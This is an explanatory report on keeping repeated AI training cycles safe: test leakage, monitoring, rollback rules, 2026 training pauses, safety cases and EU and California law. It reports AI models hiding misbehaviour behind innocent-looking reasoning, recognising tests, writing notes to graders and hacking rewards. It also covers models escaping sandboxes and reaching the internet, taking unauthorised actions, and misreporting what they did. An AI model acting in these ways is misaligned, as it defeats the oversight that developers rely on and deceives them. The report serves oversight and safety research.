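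Test questions can also leak into training through stored logs, public discussion or a dataset that contains near-copies. A developer can hold back part of the test set and introduce some unused questions each cycle. If the new checkpoint beats the original by more on the old questions than on the new ones, it has probably learned the old questions. Leaks can be deliberate too. Pu and colleagues report contamination and an unauthorised swap of checkpoints in a benchmark where AI agents carry out the post-training.

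Even a secret test becomes less useful if its results repeatedly guide training, because each choice based on them favours models that happen to do well on that test. One method that Pu and colleagues describe reveals only whether a candidate passed, and accounts for the release of that information in its error rate.

Some models recognise tests as tests without having seen the questions. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and found signs that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception tests as evaluations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because the model often remarked that they were tests. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a review of recent research, reports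 that recognising tests also explains part of the apparent success of training against scheming.

Kaplan's questions also looked like tests, with an average rating of 6 out of 7, but answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others. This suggests that recognizing a test did not distort his results, though he did not study a model that hides drift on purpose. Developers can add questions drawn from real use and check whether features related to evaluations become more active over the cycles.

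A monitor can stop working if training rewards the model for satisfying it. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. A reading of the model's internal state could fail in the same way if it became part of the reward, because training could lower the reading without removing the behaviour. Choosing the checkpoint with the best reading creates the same pressure, but more weakly.

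Some developers already collect such signals during training. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. A developer can keep an independent check by reserving at least one monitor that never affects the reward, the training data or the choice of checkpoint.

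## Deciding whether another cycle may run

When a cycle ends, the developer can start the next one from the new checkpoint, repeat the cycle with different data or a different reward, return to an earlier checkpoint, or stop. Developers who return to an earlier checkpoint usually change the data or reward too, since the old ones would probably produce the same fault again. The developer should write down the rules for this choice before seeing any results, because a large gain in capability makes it easy to excuse a poor safety score.

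### A worked example

Suppose that a developer trains a coding agent in cycles and fixes these rules in advance:

1. If a checkpoint breaks any safety or drift limit, no cycle may start from it. The developer returns to the last checkpoint within every limit, changes the data or reward that caused the fault, and repeats the cycle.
2. If the repeat breaks the same limit, training stops.
3. Training also stops when a cycle adds fewer than two points to the coding score.
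4. Otherwise, the next cycle may run.

The results below are invented.

| Measure | Limit | Original | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 3 repeated | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved | 2 points gained per cycle | 50% | 56% | 61% | 67% | 64% | 65% |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% or more | 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Agent tasks with an unauthorised action | 2% or less | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
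| False claims the model agrees with | 11% or less | 8% | 9% | 10% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Decision | | | Continue | Continue | Return and repeat | Continue | Stop |

The model from the third cycle has the best coding score but exceeds the limits on unauthorised actions and on agreement with false claims. Unauthorised actions jumped in cycle 3, so returning to the cycle 2 checkpoint removes nearly all of the increase. Agreement with false claims has been rising since the first cycle, so returning to that checkpoint removes only half of the rise. The developer also has to find what rewarded agreement in all three cycles, or repeating cycle 3 will probably break that limit again.

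The repeated cycle ends with a coding score three points lower. Some of those points may have depended on the unauthorised actions, in which case the higher score overstated the model's skill.

The rules also need to specify who bears the burden of proof. If the developer ran 1,000 agent tasks, a measured rate of 1.6% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%. Cycle 2 passes if the 2% limit applies to the measured rate, but fails if the developer must show that the true rate is below 2%. Showing that would take about 3,800 tasks at the same measured rate.

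### Going back and patching

In February 2026, during reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint from before two unwanted habits appeared. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also started adding many disclaimers to get a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the environments (the tasks and their scoring) to keep the model from learning these habits again.

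The company could instead have kept the latest checkpoint and penalised notes to reviewers. That would probably have stopped the notes, but the model had learned to write for whoever grades it, and it might still have done so in other ways that no one had thought to penalise.

Anthropic has tested how far such learning can spread. It deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated system it ran in), attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several released models, did not behave as badly. Faulty environments made up a far larger share of the training than in a normal run, so the experiment doesn't measure the danger of three bad days. But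 it does mean that a developer who finds one symptom can't assume nothing else is wrong.

Later training on clean data may not remove the fault either. Pu and colleagues describe how this happened with Hyperagents, a system that rewrites its own instructions between rounds. Some tasks used security certificates that software would normally reject, so the system added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Someone could find and delete that line of text, but a fault in a model's weights is much harder to locate.

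Rolling the model back works only if the developer knows roughly when the fault began and has a checkpoint from before then. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat for rewards until late in training. If a trait grows by a point per cycle, the original model may be the only clean checkpoint. Patching can also work, since Anthropic reports that training environments designed for alignment substantially reduced cheating. A developer who patches the model should test it in situations the patch did not cover.

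Returning to old weights also leaves the discarded model's outputs in use. In guidelines from September 2026, OpenAI proposes that developers should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, including data it generated and answers it graded, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*).

### What has made developers stop

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, compared leading developers' safety policies and found that they provide for a halt to development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. The decisions of 2026 give a better idea of what makes a company stop in practice.

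| When | Developer | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | One run, which lost three days of training | Signs of cheating for rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments, for about a month | Faulty environments arriving faster than staff could check them |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face by its agents, and a new model's possible cyber capabilities |
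| Reported 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks | Unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of its next pretraining run | A higher safety standard, with no specific incident |

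Only the February decision clearly resembles the worked example, where the model was returned to an earlier checkpoint because of a habit it had learned in training. Most of the other decisions followed a failure of containment or of the training system, though misalignment may have contributed to some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as saying in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

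During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and recertified before another run could use it. The company had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. A developer that trains in several cycles can run this kind of inspection between them, since a faulty environment otherwise does its damage again in every cycle.

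OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more gradual approach. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Finding a fault in a small run takes less compute than finding it in the full run, but a small run may not reveal faults that appear only at scale, as happened in the majority-vote experiments with small sets of problems.

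OpenAI also has a rule for pausing activity during a run. It aims for its monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The activity could therefore continue for nearly an hour after it is detected. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

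### The September pause at OpenAI

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October.

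During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses and had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI has since built a central stop control, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Within 35 seconds of a stop command, it prevents research jobs from producing further model output. It is built into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team adding its own off switch.

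OpenAI's stated reasons for resuming were about containment, monitoring and shutdown, but what the model learned from the episode also matters for the next cycle. If a run rewards a model for completing a task by getting around a restriction, the latest checkpoint may be more likely to do so again, however well the developer has repaired the restriction. The developer should therefore check whether any update used transcripts of the episode and, if so, restart from a checkpoint saved before that update.

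### Safety cases and the power to refuse

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. A safety case for a training cycle needs a different argument, because the model the cycle will produce doesn't exist yet. The developer must argue that training will do no serious harm while it runs, and that staff will notice if the model becomes dangerous.

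On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could repeat SFT or distillation without preparing a safety document.

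The proposed evidence includes:

- checks of the training data, by people and by AI agents, and an analysis of earlier runs
- alignment tests, with thresholds that block the run, and a record of whether the model recognises tests
- automated graders that can't see the model's written reasoning
- attacks on the sandboxes by checkpoints from frontier training runs
- transcripts that no one can alter afterwards
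- an automatic pause if a serious alert goes unanswered

For a multi-cycle schedule, the analysis of earlier runs is the most useful part of the document, because a document that covers only the next cycle would not show that a trait has been growing since the first cycle.

OpenAI's proposal gives a veto over each run to several senior managers, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the veto to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

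A veto is stronger than the power OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives its internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards that the company's leaders can reject. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. At Anthropic, high-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

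Final approval may matter less than the many small decisions before it. Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags from its automated monitors, so faulty environments stayed in training longer. An executive with a veto would see only the evidence that reviewers had not dismissed. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A model can therefore go through ten cycles of reinforcement learning in the research stage without triggering one of these reviews. The September proposal would fill this gap if OpenAI applies it to every cycle.

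### GPT-6.1 Astra as a starting point

In late September, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pressing on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. According to the newspaper's report, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and for future GPT-6 models. The September pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

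In its November post, OpenAI says it holds back models that need more time to meet its safety standards, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. For the next cycle, the important question is where the two faults came from.

| Where the fault began | What a new run from the base model inherits | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing through the weights, though the same reward could teach it again | Test checkpoints from throughout the run |
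| SFT | Nothing through the weights, though the same examples could teach it again | Test the model straight after SFT |
| Pretraining or mid-training | The tendency itself | Give this base model and an older one the same short SFT, then compare them |

If OpenAI is using "base model" in the usual sense, the new run will discard the changes that reinforcement learning made to GPT-6.1 Astra's weights. If it means a checkpoint that has already had some reinforcement learning, the new run may start with the same faults. If GPT-6 Astra came from the same base model, its better scores would suggest that later training caused the decline.

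OpenAI would also need to know whether GPT-6.1 Astra wrote or graded any data for the new run, and which rewards or environments had changed since GPT-6 Astra. A short trial without the suspect environments could test the likely cause before a full run. OpenAI should then give the new model some tests of honesty and permission that no one used while making the repair.

Not releasing the model protects users but leaves all of these questions unanswered. A company can reasonably keep a base model while discarding a bad result, as Anthropic did on a smaller scale in February. Anthropic had identified the habits, found a checkpoint without them and changed the environments that produced them. Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI has done the same.

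### What the law requires

The EU and California rules on another training cycle depend on who does the training, how much computing it uses, whether it changes the risks and whether the model is released. Neither set of rules requires a completely new assessment just because a developer starts another cycle.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run. Any further training by the same company, before or after release, counts as part of the same model's life. Another cycle therefore doesn't create a new model in law, and the company's duties continue throughout. For models with systemic risk, which are the largest and most capable, these duties include assessing and reducing the risks.

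A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changes. In the seven-trait study, a few hundred pairs of answers were enough to change a small model's character, and training on them takes a negligible share of the original compute.

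The duty to update an assessment is closer to what multi-cycle training requires. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* explains that, under the EU rules, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if post-training changes the model's capabilities. For its most capable models, it also considers at least every six months whether to update the report. A developer could run many cycles in six months, so whether the report is updated between those reviews depends on how the company judges that capabilities have changed. This would be harder to judge for a cycle that weakened refusals without improving any skill than for one that doubled a coding score.

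California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the threshold after three cycles of 4 × 10²⁴ operations each. The developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

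Intermediate checkpoints get less attention than released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit both sets of rules, applies its risk assessments to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from getting around oversight. The company's voluntary Preparedness Framework goes further in one respect by requiring safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

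Both companies have since proposed stricter rules. OpenAI suggests that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability, but does not say who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Under either rule, a cycle that makes a model less safe without making it more capable might not trigger a review.

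### What outsiders can check

Outside auditors can learn little about a model's training cycles from the finished model, so they need access to checkpoints and records. In its contribution to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers had access over several months to versions of GPT-4o from different stages of training. Testers with such access could compare checkpoints and see when a fault appeared.

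The auditor METR recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate helps outsiders judge how quickly the cycles are producing more capable models, but not whether a particular checkpoint is safe to start another cycle from.

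METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. Neither organisation had verified the repairs by 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

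Companies could make such checks easier by publishing their plans before a run. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests disclosing the expected dates, computing power, data and capability level, along with how the company will monitor risks during training. For a multi-cycle schedule, the most useful additions would be the starting checkpoint, the reference model and the limits that would stop the next cycle. An auditor who receives these details before the results can check whether the company followed its rules.
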